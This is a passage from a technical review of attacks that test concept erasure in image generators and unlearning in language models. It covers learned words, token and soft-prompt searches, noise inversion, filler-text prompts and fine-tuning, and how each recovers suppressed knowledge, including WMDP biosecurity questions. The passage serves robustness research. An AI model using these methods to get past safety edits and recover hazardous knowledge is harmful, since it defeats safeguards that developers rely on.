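These results would prove little if Textual Inversion could make any model draw anything, so Pham and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they learned words for four film characters. A search of LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned web images, found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. Second, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left every 0 out of one model's training data. A learned word for 0 worked worse in that model.

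These checks rule out the extreme case, in which the example pictures determine the result regardless of what the model has learned. They do not show how much the pictures contributed to a score of 60%, because Pham and colleagues present sample images but no scores. The digit model is also a weak control. A model trained only on the digits 1 to 9 has learned little that it could use to build a 0, whereas a large generator trained without French horns would still have had trumpets, tubas and polished brass among its training images. Textual Inversion was, after all, made for objects that were not in the model's training data. A stricter control would be to learn a word for "French horn" on a full-size generator trained without horns, and to score its pictures with the same classifier.

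### Searching for real tokens

A search limited to real tokens is less able to introduce a concept that the model lacks. UnlearnDiffAtk, the method of *To Generate or Not?* (2023), looks for a few tokens that make the edited model's noise estimates fit a picture of the erased concept. It uses essentially the same loss as Textual Inversion but produces a hard prompt. For objects and styles, the search usually adjusts three tokens. With a vocabulary of about 49,000, three tokens hold at most 47 bits, while a learned word for Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 768 freely adjustable numbers. Describing an unfamiliar object in 47 bits would be hard unless existing words already came close. Success with a hard prompt is therefore better evidence that the model kept the concept than success with a learned word.

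Lu and colleagues ran both searches on seven erasure methods, including gradient ascent, task vectors, RECE and STEREO, using ten objects and three art styles. Gradient ascent trains the generator to increase its loss on 500 pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then scales up the resulting weight change and subtracts it from the base model. RECE repeatedly searches for embeddings that still produce the concept and uses an exact formula to edit the model so that they no longer do, much as UCE does with names. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts, then fine-tunes the model to resist them.

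| Method | Ordinary name | Learned word | Hard prompt | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

Hard prompts usually recovered far less than learned words, but they recovered more against the task vector method and gradient ascent. A learned word's extra freedom therefore does not guarantee that the search will find a better input.

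The gradient ascent row is also relevant to the missing control. Lu and colleagues gave Textual Inversion 100 example pictures per concept and 3,000 steps, but the resulting words produced the concept in only 0.6% of images. This suggests that example pictures are not always enough to add a concept that a full-size generator lacks. The comparison is imperfect because gradient ascent actively pushes the model away from such pictures, which is different from never having seen them.

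The scores depend on the search as well as the edit. Pham and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used ESD-u to erase objects, but Pham's group recovered 60.1% and Lu's group recovered 31.8%. Each group trained its own edited models. Their searches also used different numbers of pictures and steps, and their learning rates differed by a factor of ten.

A model that resists searches for adversarial prompts may not resist searches for learned words, and vice versa. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AdvUnlearn, which trains a model against adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for hard prompts, recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts, while a learned word recovered it in 44%. With ESD, hard prompts succeeded in 32% of attempts and learned words in 8%. Many of the pictures from learned words were portraits of Van Gogh, which a style classifier counts as failures.

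### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues explain the differences in their table with two mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides the image, so the concept's name no longer leads to the concept, but the model may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model toward the concept, but the model has become unlikely to produce such images and generates something similar instead. They place UCE and both versions of ESD in the avoidance group and gradient ascent in the destruction group.

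To look for the mechanisms directly, Lu and colleagues applied several of the methods at increasing strengths and used CLIP to measure how far the pictures for the erased name moved from the originals. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily further away and tended to converge on one substitute. With ESD, they became varied, like pictures from an empty prompt, and stronger edits changed them little. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so this test alone is not enough to classify a method.

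Their recovery scores look more like a scale than two groups. ESD-x and ESD-u are variants of one method, yet learned words recovered about twice as much from ESD-x as from ESD-u. The hard-prompt scores range from 3.7% to 26.8%, with no gap between neighboring scores larger than about six points. RECE resembles UCE in tests with learned words but resembles gradient ascent in tests with hard prompts. Lu and colleagues themselves write that the division is not absolute, partly because the task vector method and STEREO resisted recovery less well in tests that supplied part of a picture.

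The erasure methods that best resisted learned words also tended to do the most damage to unrelated concepts. The base model drew recognizable objects about 78% of the time. The three most resistant methods lowered this rate to between 52% and 60% for unrelated concepts, while the other four kept it above 70%. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between recovery with a learned word and accuracy on unrelated concepts is 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order.

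A general loss of drawing ability in the resistant models can explain only a small part of the difference. For UCE, the recovery score is 95% of the score for unrelated concepts, so a learned word worked almost as well as an ordinary name for something the edit had not targeted. The figure is 45% for ESD-u, 12% for STEREO and 1% for gradient ascent. The gradient ascent model could still draw about half of the unrelated objects, so its near-total failure on the erased ones was specific to them.

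### Searching the starting noise

Some recent tests use no words in the prompt. The DDIM sampler adds no randomness after the start, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. This lets testers run the process backwards, from a picture to starting noise that would produce it. In their method, TINA, Xiang and colleagues do this with the edited model and an empty prompt, then use the same model to generate a picture from that noise. They reason that erasure methods mainly cut the link between words and pictures, so the edit blocks nothing when the prompt is empty.

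Each backward step has to satisfy

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. The noisier latent $z_t$ is the unknown, and it appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to give the network $z_{t-1}$ instead, which causes small errors that build up over 50 steps. TINA takes the shortcut's answer as a first guess and adjusts $z_t$ up to 25 times, until the two sides nearly agree.

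For the tench, a freshwater fish, TINA succeeded on 68% to 78% of pictures, depending on which of five erasure methods had been used. Against the erasure method STEREO, it succeeded on 72%, compared with 2% for both learned words and UnlearnDiffAtk. Xiang and colleagues presented this as proof that the visual knowledge was still in the models.

A control by the same group, reported in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), undermines that conclusion. When applied to a U-Net with random weights, which had never learned anything, TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of attempts and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. Its Van Gogh scores on the edited models had ranged from 44%, for STEREO, to 80%, so the random network scored higher than STEREO. Success with TINA is therefore not evidence that a model kept the concept.

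The reason is that the starting noise can carry the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it consists of 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the latent of the finished image. In the random network, the search found "noise" that was nothing like real noise. A latent with $D$ numbers should have an average squared length of

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

where $z_0$ is the latent of the original picture and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as noise replaces the picture. The squared length should therefore grow toward $D$, but in the random network it shrank. TINA+ penalizes any latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below $m_t$. It also skips the first tenth of the backward steps by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. With these changes, the random network's score fell to 0% for both the style and the face.

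On edited models, TINA+ still recovered 75% of tenches and 89.5% of churches, averaged over eight erasure methods. For Van Gogh's style, the scores ranged from 46% to 74%. It also worked on PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After an ESD edit, PixArt drew no recognizable parachutes from ordinary prompts, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 attempts.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether a random network is a fair comparison. A random network lacks all knowledge of what pictures look like, including the erased concept. People routinely use inversion to edit their own photographs, including photographs of things absent from the generator's training data, so a trained generator without the concept might also pass the test. The generator that Ren and colleagues trained without paintings would be a better control for Van Gogh's style. The scores for objects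 are also suspiciously uniform. For churches, TINA+ scored between 90% and 94% with seven of the eight methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk scored between 4% and 98% with the same seven.

Some evidence suggests that the noise doesn't simply carry the whole picture. In TINA's failures with STEREO, the painting's composition came back without Van Gogh's brushwork, which should also have returned if the noise had carried everything. Xiang and colleagues also found that the recovered noise for four objects looked alike, while the activations it caused inside the edited models formed a separate cluster for each object. But any network that redraws a picture of a church probably has church-like activations, even if it hadn't learned about churches before.

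Weng and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test, without TINA's corrections, and detected the erased object in more than 92% of pictures for each of ESD, UCE and Receler. They remark that the inverted noise inherently preserves information about the concept. When they added the object's name to the prompt, the rate fell but stayed above 50%. The drop fits the idea that these edits act mainly through words.

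Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that recovery tests differ in how much information about the concept they supply, so a higher score can be weaker evidence that the model retained it. When Xiang and colleagues tested churches on the STEREO model, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 10% of attempts and TINA+ in 78%. UnlearnDiffAtk added only a few tokens, which can hardly have described a church to a model that had no concept of one. TINA+ used starting noise calculated from pictures of churches, and nobody has yet reported how a generator trained without churches would score on that test.

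## Optimized inputs that recover knowledge in language models

A tester has to search over prompts, because a language model has no starting noise to adjust. The tester adds to a question about the removed subject and keeps changing the addition until the edited model answers. As with image generators, the addition can be a hard prompt, made of real tokens, or a soft prompt, made of embedding vectors that need not correspond to real tokens.

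### Searching over tokens and over embeddings

A hard prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about $10^{450}$ forms, so no program can try them all. It also can't improve a token little by little, because there is no token halfway between "horn" and "trumpet". The usual method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works around this by estimating the effect of each possible swap. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe the estimate as a linear approximation, which amounts to

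$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{new}}-\mathcal{J}_{\text{old}}\approx\nabla_e\mathcal{J}\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the loss to minimize, and $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the vectors representing the two tokens. GCG picks the swaps with the lowest estimated loss, tests them on the model, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats.

The estimate is only accurate for small changes, and a token swap is a large one. Suppose an embedding were a single number $x$, the loss were $(x-1)^2$, and the vocabulary had two tokens, at 0 and 3. At 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, so the formula predicts that moving to 3 will lower the loss by 6, but the loss rises to 4. A soft prompt could move in small steps to $x=1$, where the loss is 0, but no token has that embedding.

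The loss is far more irregular with a real model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared gradients with random signals as a guide for GCG, in attempts to hijack AI agents rather than recover knowledge. It suggests that the loss may be too noisy for gradients to offer much advantage over a broad random search.

Soft prompts avoid token swaps. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) updated all the vectors at once, moving every number a small fixed distance in the direction that lowered the loss. This method took nine steps on average to make safety-trained models comply with requests, which by their estimate was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens.

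### Questions about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues also ran one of the first tests of optimized inputs on language models after unlearning. They tested a version of Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. They prepared 55 questions with short answers and counted a response as correct if it contained the right keyword. The base model answered 19 correctly (34.5%), and the fine-tuned model answered 2 (3.6%).

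The search optimized each soft prompt to make the model begin an agreeable reply, and the researchers checked that these target replies did not reveal the answers. A soft prompt can hold a lot of information, but the search never used the answers, so it could not have put them into the prompt.

One soft prompt shared by all the questions worked better than a separate one for each, and a single vector worked better than twenty. The best shared prompt reached 25.5%, or 30.9% when answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers were also counted. With twenty vectors, the 25.5% fell to 16.4%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the search gets better at producing the agreeable opening but not the facts. A shared prompt optimized on a quarter of the questions still reached 28.6% on the rest, so it did not need to be optimized on a question to recover the answer.

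Repeated sampling did almost as well without any optimized prompt. With 100 random responses to each question, at least one was correct for 27.8% of the questions. Soft prompts and sampling together reached 38.2%, or 21 questions, two more than the base model had answered.

That does not mean that the edited model knew more than the base model, or even as much. The 38.2% is a cumulative score, which counts a question as solved if any of the responses is right, while the base model had one attempt per question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is

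$$1-(1-p)^m$$

A model that is right 1% of the time would solve 63% of questions if given 100 attempts at each. A fair comparison would give the base model the same number of attempts.

Cumulative scoring also uses the answer key to pick out a correct response, whereas a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 100 responses to believe. Choosing the best of 100 responses can add up to 6.6 bits of information for each question. A model that retained the characters' names but none of the plot could score well by naming them in turn. Sampling a model not trained on the books would show how much of the 27.8% could come from such guesses.

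Soft prompts also raised scores on TOFU, the questions about fictitious authors. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with the correct answer, rose from below 0.3 to at least 0.49 for two edited models. Some of the increase may come from more fluent sentences or from patterns common to all TOFU answers, so it is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than correct names and places.

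### Prompt changes without optimization

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried prompt changes that needed no search. They rewrote the WMDP-Bio questions as conversations or poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, or put meaningless filler text in front of them. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families.

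They checked whether the model's next token was the right letter, compared the logits of A, B, C and D even when the model produced something else, and trained small classifiers to predict the right answer from each layer's activations. The last two measurements could reveal knowledge that did not appear in the model's output.

One kind of filler text restored much of the knowledge suppressed by Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to avoid words that it would itself associate with expertise in the forbidden subject. The filler raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the base model. Accuracy measured from the logits was nearly the same, and the classifiers also became much more accurate. In separate runs that used only logits, the same filler helped every ELM model but hardly affected models treated with RMU or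 with TAR, which is designed to withstand fine-tuning.

| Edited model | Plain question | With filler text |
|---|---|---|
| ELM on Zephyr-7B | 30.2% | 55.1% |
| ELM on Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| ELM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0% | 53.7% |
| RMU on Zephyr-7B | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.7% | 28.0% |
| TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.8% | 30.3% |

The ELM result is hard to explain as re-teaching. The filler contained nothing about biology, and choosing the best of about twenty prompt changes adds at most 5 bits of information, while 57.3% accuracy on 1,273 questions requires at least 430. The rest of the information must have been in the edited weights, although some of it may be general biology that a retrained model would also know.

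The RMU version of Zephyr-7B answered only 37% of the plain questions with a letter. On the other questions, the option with the highest logit was correct only 25.2% of the time, which is chance. This is evidence against the explanation that the model knew those answers but failed to express them in the right form. When it did give a letter, it was right 39% of the time, probably because some questions did not trigger RMU's disturbance, so the model kept both its knowledge and its ability to answer in the right format.

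The classifiers found no meaningful information in the RMU model's activations, with or without the filler. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign of robust removal, but it is weak evidence because RMU works by disturbing the activations. A classifier trained on disturbed activations can't show what the weights would produce without the disturbance.

Gradient difference, TAR and two other methods withstood the prompt changes, but they had also lowered the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge. Their resistance may therefore partly reflect a broader loss of ability.

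### Optimized hard prompts on five methods

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) ran Enhanced GCG, the token search that favors prompts that bring the edited model's activations closer to the base model's. They tested it on RMU, ELM and three methods that train directly on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget text relative to the base model, SimNPO lowers it without using the base model as a reference, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with the retain set. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after the search.

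| Method | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.1% | not tested | 65.9% | not tested |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 31.7% | 36.4% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 26.6% | 49.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 51.7% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 45.6% | 41.4% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 30.7% | 47.4% |

On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO scored only about one point apart before the prompt search, so they looked equally thorough. After the search, they scored 32 points apart. An ordinary test score is a poor guide to how much knowledge an optimized prompt can recover.

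The search lowered the score for SimNPO on Zephyr-7B below the 45.6% reached with the unchanged questions, so it did not find the best prompt. A better search could also raise the low scores for RMU.

Two other attacks, which used dialogue and did not need the model's weights, usually left accuracy near chance. The main exception was again ELM on Zephyr-7B, where a multi-turn conversation raised accuracy to 54.1%, higher than the optimized prompt did. Adding worked examples from other biology questions to the prompt raised the same model's accuracy to as much as 55.8%, but had little or no effect on most other models. Both results fit the earlier finding that even filler text can get around ELM.

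RMU resisted recovery, but it also caused damage that general tests can miss. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write 100 harmless, expert-level biology questions on subjects close to the forbidden ones. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these from 98% to 47%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only about one point. The damage does not fully explain the resistance, because Llama-3-8B models treated with OrthoGrad and SimNPO also scored below 40% on the harmless questions, and the search still recovered most of the removed knowledge from both.

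### How a search can fail while the knowledge remains

Dang, Pham and colleagues offer a reason why GCG does badly against RMU. RMU trains one layer to turn any forbidden text into roughly the same vector. They assume that it succeeds, so that the activations at that layer are

$$h(x)=c\,\mathbf{u}+\varepsilon$$

for every prompt $x$ about the subject, where $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is RMU's fixed random vector and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. The later layers compute the answer from $h$, so the chain rule gives the gradient that the search relies on:

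$$\nabla_x\mathcal{J}=\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_h\mathcal{J}$$

If $h$ hardly changes when the prompt changes, the first factor is close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. GCG then cannot usefully rank the possible swaps. A soft prompt allows more freedom in choosing the input, but it would have the same problem because its gradient passes through the same layer.

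A flat loss does not indicate whether the later layers still hold the knowledge, and it describes only the prompts near the starting point. A prompt that did not trigger the disturbance could still work, but a search that follows the gradient would not find it.

There is good evidence that such knowledge can remain in a model when a prompt search fails to recover it. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested several forms of representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. One, which used a random vector, reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.9% to 26.8%. A prompt search with Enhanced GCG raised it only to 30.1%, but editing the weights to remove the direction that unlearning had introduced raised it to 62.8%. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports the same pattern for RMU itself, with 27.4% accuracy after the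 prompt search and 61.2% after the weight edit.

*Beyond forgetting* attributes the failed searches to uninformative gradients, but the 2024 derivation does not fully cover its methods. The variant with the random vector trains the activations toward

$$h_{\text{base}}(x)+c\,\mathbf{u}$$

which still depends on the prompt through the base model's activations. The gradient need not vanish there, although a large fixed vector might drown out the part that varies. When the researchers used a direction associated with refusing requests instead of a random one, the search raised accuracy from 26.2% to 41.4%, so it must have found some useful signal.

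Results for RMU vary too. Enhanced GCG reached nearly 55% in the original test on an RMU model, far above the 27.4% and 36.4% that later groups found. Adaptive RMU, Dang, Pham and colleagues' own variant, went from 29.4% to 41.3% in the 2025 tests. The flat gradient could plausibly hinder the search, but the 2024 paper derives it from an assumption about the activations, and how much it hinders the search seems to depend on the details of the edit and the search method.

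Altering questions can get around RMU without using gradients to optimize the input all the way to an answer. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* tested altered versions of the WMDP-Bio questions, and at one level of alteration the RMU model scored only 2.2 points below the base model. This small gap overstates the recovery if the alterations also made the questions harder for the base model. But altered questions improved the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, by up to 29%.

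### Whether an optimized prompt carries the answers

A successful search can also mislead, because the prompt itself may contain what the model appears to remember. Diamant and colleagues tried a method called PAIR, in which another language model writes a prompt, reads the response and revises the prompt. Some of the prompts stated the answer outright. The researchers added a check for this, but other prompts contained hints that the check could not catch. For instance, a prompt asking for the capital of Australia might first mention a planned city between Sydney and Melbourne. They left PAIR out of their final results.

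Feng and colleagues argue that the token strings produced by Enhanced GCG could carry answers less visibly. A 100-token prompt has room for them because it can hold about 1,500 bits, and by the formula given earlier, 55% accuracy on the test requires only about 380.

But a prompt's capacity doesn't show what it contains. Any 100 tokens have the same capacity, including a weather report with no biology in it. The prompt could carry the answers only if it got them from some source during the search and the edited model could decode them.

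The answers to the few questions used in the search contain at most 18 bits of information, so a large leak could only come from the base model. In Enhanced GCG, the base model supplies target activations for those questions. These activations could in principle contain some information about the other 1,290 or so answers, but probably not hundreds of bits.

To support their argument, Feng and colleagues ran an experiment in which answers could leak into the prompt much more easily than in the original attack. They optimized the prompt on a model overfitted to the test, so the gradients passed through weights that contained all the answers. In the original attack, the gradients pass through the edited model. The untouched model's rise from 39.9% to 53.8% therefore does not show that a base model leaks answers when it only supplies activations for a few questions.

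To test whether that prompt carried answers, one could overfit the model to a scrambled answer key and repeat the search. If the new prompt carries answers, it should push the untouched model toward the scrambled ones. If it only helps with the multiple-choice format, it should still raise accuracy on the real answers. For the original attack, a simpler precaution would be to drop the base model from the search and see how much accuracy remains.

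### Letters and written answers

The format of the question can matter as much as the prompt. Most of the WMDP-Bio scores above come from comparing the probabilities a model gives to the four answer letters. Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce the answer in words. With the Enhanced GCG prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when scored by letter and 26.3% when scored by text.

The second figure, 26.3%, is hard to interpret because the paper describes the text test in two ways. In one, the test compares the probabilities of the four written answers. Guessing scores 25% on that test, so 26.3% would mean almost no recovery. In the other, the test checks what the model writes freely, where a lucky guess is much less likely and 26.3% could represent a good deal of knowledge. In either case, the prompt seems to have helped the model choose a letter much more than state a fact. That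 could happen if the prompt carried information about letters, or if it restored the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

A third test in the paper measured how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer. The idea comes from the adversarial compression ratio, a measure of memorization that divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce it. If five tokens are enough to make a model recite a forty-token sentence, the model must have supplied most of the sentence.

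Feng and colleagues searched for such additions to 100 questions from each part of WMDP and counted how often a sufficiently short one existed. The results depended on the form of the answer. When the model only had to choose among four letters, the RMU and NPO models did almost as well as the base model. When the right letter had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, both did much worse. When the models had to write out the answers to the biology questions, the RMU model succeeded less often than the base model and the NPO model succeeded more often.

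The short prompts are better evidence of retained knowledge when the answer is long than when it is a multiple-choice letter. Each search used the correct answer as its target, so the prompt it found could be supplying that answer. Specifying one of four letters takes only 2 bits, while a single token can hold about 15, so one token may be enough to push a model toward any letter, right or wrong. Searching for equally short prompts that produce the wrong letters would show how often this happens.

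## Fine-tuning that restores knowledge in language models

Fine-tuning an edited language model on the facts a developer removed would only re-teach them. Some testers have instead counted how many training steps or examples the model needs before it answers correctly. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows what count would distinguish hidden from deleted knowledge. In their own test, they fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts and then ask it about others.

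### Training on some facts and testing on others

Suppose a developer removes from a language model the facts that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Someone then trains the model on the first fact. If the model also gives the right year for Pac-Man, that year was probably still in the weights, because neither date helps anyone guess the other.

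Deeb and Roger do this with hundreds of facts at a time and call it retraining on T:

1. They collect facts that do not help to predict one another and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. They unlearn all five groups.
3. They fine-tune the edited model on four of the groups, which make up the set T.
4. They test it on the fifth group, the set V.
5. They repeat the fine-tuning with a different group as V and average the two results.

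The unlearning mostly uses plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test use multiple-choice questions with four options. A method therefore has to remove the fact itself, not just the model's ability to recall it in one format.

Three of the four datasets contain facts that the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text.

| Dataset | Content | Source of the knowledge | What keeps T and V apart |
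|---|---|---|---|
| Years | events of the 20th century and their dates | pretraining | one exact date rarely reveals another |
| MMLU | exam questions | pretraining | T and V cover different subject areas |
| WMDP-Deduped | a filtered part of the WMDP benchmark | pretraining | a filter removed similar questions |
| Random Birthdays | invented names and birth years | fine-tuning | the years are random |

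The main experiments use Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer (RIA). RIA trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as a fact. One such sentence might be "Pac-Man came out in 1978." Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%.

### The recovery rate

They summarize each result as a ratio:

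$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the edited model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the base model after training on } T}$$

The base model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with the question format may help it too. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods hid most of the information without removing it.

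The ratio does not subtract lucky guesses. If the base model scores 80% and the edited model scores 25%, the same as guessing, the recovery rate is 25/80, or 31%, although the edited model knows nothing. Subtracting the guessing score $g$ from both accuracies fixes this:

$$\frac{a_{\text{edited}}-g}{a_{\text{base}}-g}$$

This correction gives 0% in the example, but it lowers high rates much less. With a base score of 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means that the edited model scored 52.8%. The corrected rate is 79%, so the main result holds.

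Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%. Even after this damage, training on T raised accuracy on the forgotten dates to a high level, so the edit had not removed them.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with slightly different versions of the datasets. The last column is corrected for guessing, with the base model's accuracy before any fine-tuning as the reference.

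| Dataset | Base model | After RMU | After training on T | Recovered, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 91% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| WMDP-Bio | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 64% |

In reaching the lower figure for biology, RMU also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%. Some newer methods in the same paper ended with scores close to guessing on all three datasets without that drop.

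### Birthdays that the model learned by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and RIA, though it was high for RMU. After subtracting guesses, a rate of 35% corresponds to at most 13%, even if the base model answered every question correctly. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2%, which would count as a recovery rate of 32% against a base model that scores 98%. The test therefore detected little remaining knowledge of the birthdays after gradient difference or RIA.

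An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery with gradient difference and RIA disappeared. The results for the other three datasets did not depend on the faulty data.

Training on T might undo a general tendency to hide birthdays, but not a separate block on each person's birthday. In the stress test described earlier, Deeb and Roger therefore made the model hide only some people's birthdays and still give the others, which should force the hiding to be specific. This took many attempts, but fine-tuning easily brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% back to 83%, so the test can undo at least one kind of finely targeted hiding.

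Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because the model learned them by fine-tuning, which makes relatively superficial changes that more training can reverse. But unlike the other facts, the birthdays were also random and had no links to anything else the model had learned, which could explain the result instead.

Later work on models that handle both images and text found a similar gap. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. It reports that in both pairs the invented knowledge, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, collapsed much faster during unlearning. *PULSE* (2025) measures side effects, and reports that unlearning fine-tuned knowledge lowered a general test score by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge lowered it by more than 90%. These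 studies measure how easily knowledge is removed, not whether it returns. The comparison of real and invented knowledge also mixes the two explanations again, because the invented facts were the fine-tuned ones. Mixing invented facts, such as random birthdays, into the pretraining text would separate the explanations.

Whichever explanation is right, a method's success at removing invented facts is a poor guide to whether it removes real ones. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers test removal methods on knowledge from pretraining.

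### Skills and other things the test cannot cover

The test needs facts that do not predict one another, so it cannot be used for skills. Coding, for example, cannot be divided into independent halves. If a model were trained on loops and then tested on functions, its score could rise because it recovered what it once knew about functions or because it worked them out from the loops, and nobody could say how much each contributed.

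Even for facts, independent questions are hard to collect. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, and most of those they discarded were probably suitable. The test also takes more compute than an ordinary exam, because the tester has to try several learning rates, and a model that passes may still contain the information.

### Recovery from related or harmless text

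Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training data contains none of the tested facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, called this benign relearning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related text, then made it unlearn them. When asked which character campaigns for house-elf rights, the edited model answered "Emily". After they trained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, it gave her name again.

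In a similar experiment with TOFU's fictitious authors, a model could produce a particular book title after training on material that left it out. After light unlearning, models recovered the missing names and titles in more than 70% of cases in both experiments. Recovery was harder after longer unlearning. Training for longer on the relearning material did not always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after 40 steps.

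Hu and colleagues attribute the recovery to correlation. If two names often occur together in the original training text, training on one can help bring back the other. This fits the Harry Potter case, but it cannot explain why training on exam questions in one subject restores answers in another, as happened in Deeb and Roger's MMLU test.

### A shared block that fine-tuning removes

A little calculus shows when training on one text can affect another. Suppose a training step on text $a$ moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss $L_a$. The loss on text $b$ then changes by approximately

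$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_a\cdot\nabla L_b$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $a$ also improves the model's predictions of $b$. For two unrelated facts, most of that overlap should come from general features such as the question format. Unlearning can create a new overlap, because it trains the model to fail on all the forgotten facts together.

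Imagine that the weights favor the right answer to each of many questions by an amount $k$, and that unlearning adds a single block of strength $s$ that acts on all of them. With four options, the probability of the right answer might be

$$\frac{e^{k-s}}{e^{k-s}+3}$$

If $k$ is 4 and there is no block, the probability of the right answer is 95%. A block of strength 4 lowers it to 25%, the same as guessing. Training on the date for Juan Carlos might weaken the block to 2, which would raise the probability to 71% for Pac-Man as well. If the edit had instead set $k$ to zero for each fact separately, there would be no hidden knowledge to recover, and relearning one date would leave the others at 25%.

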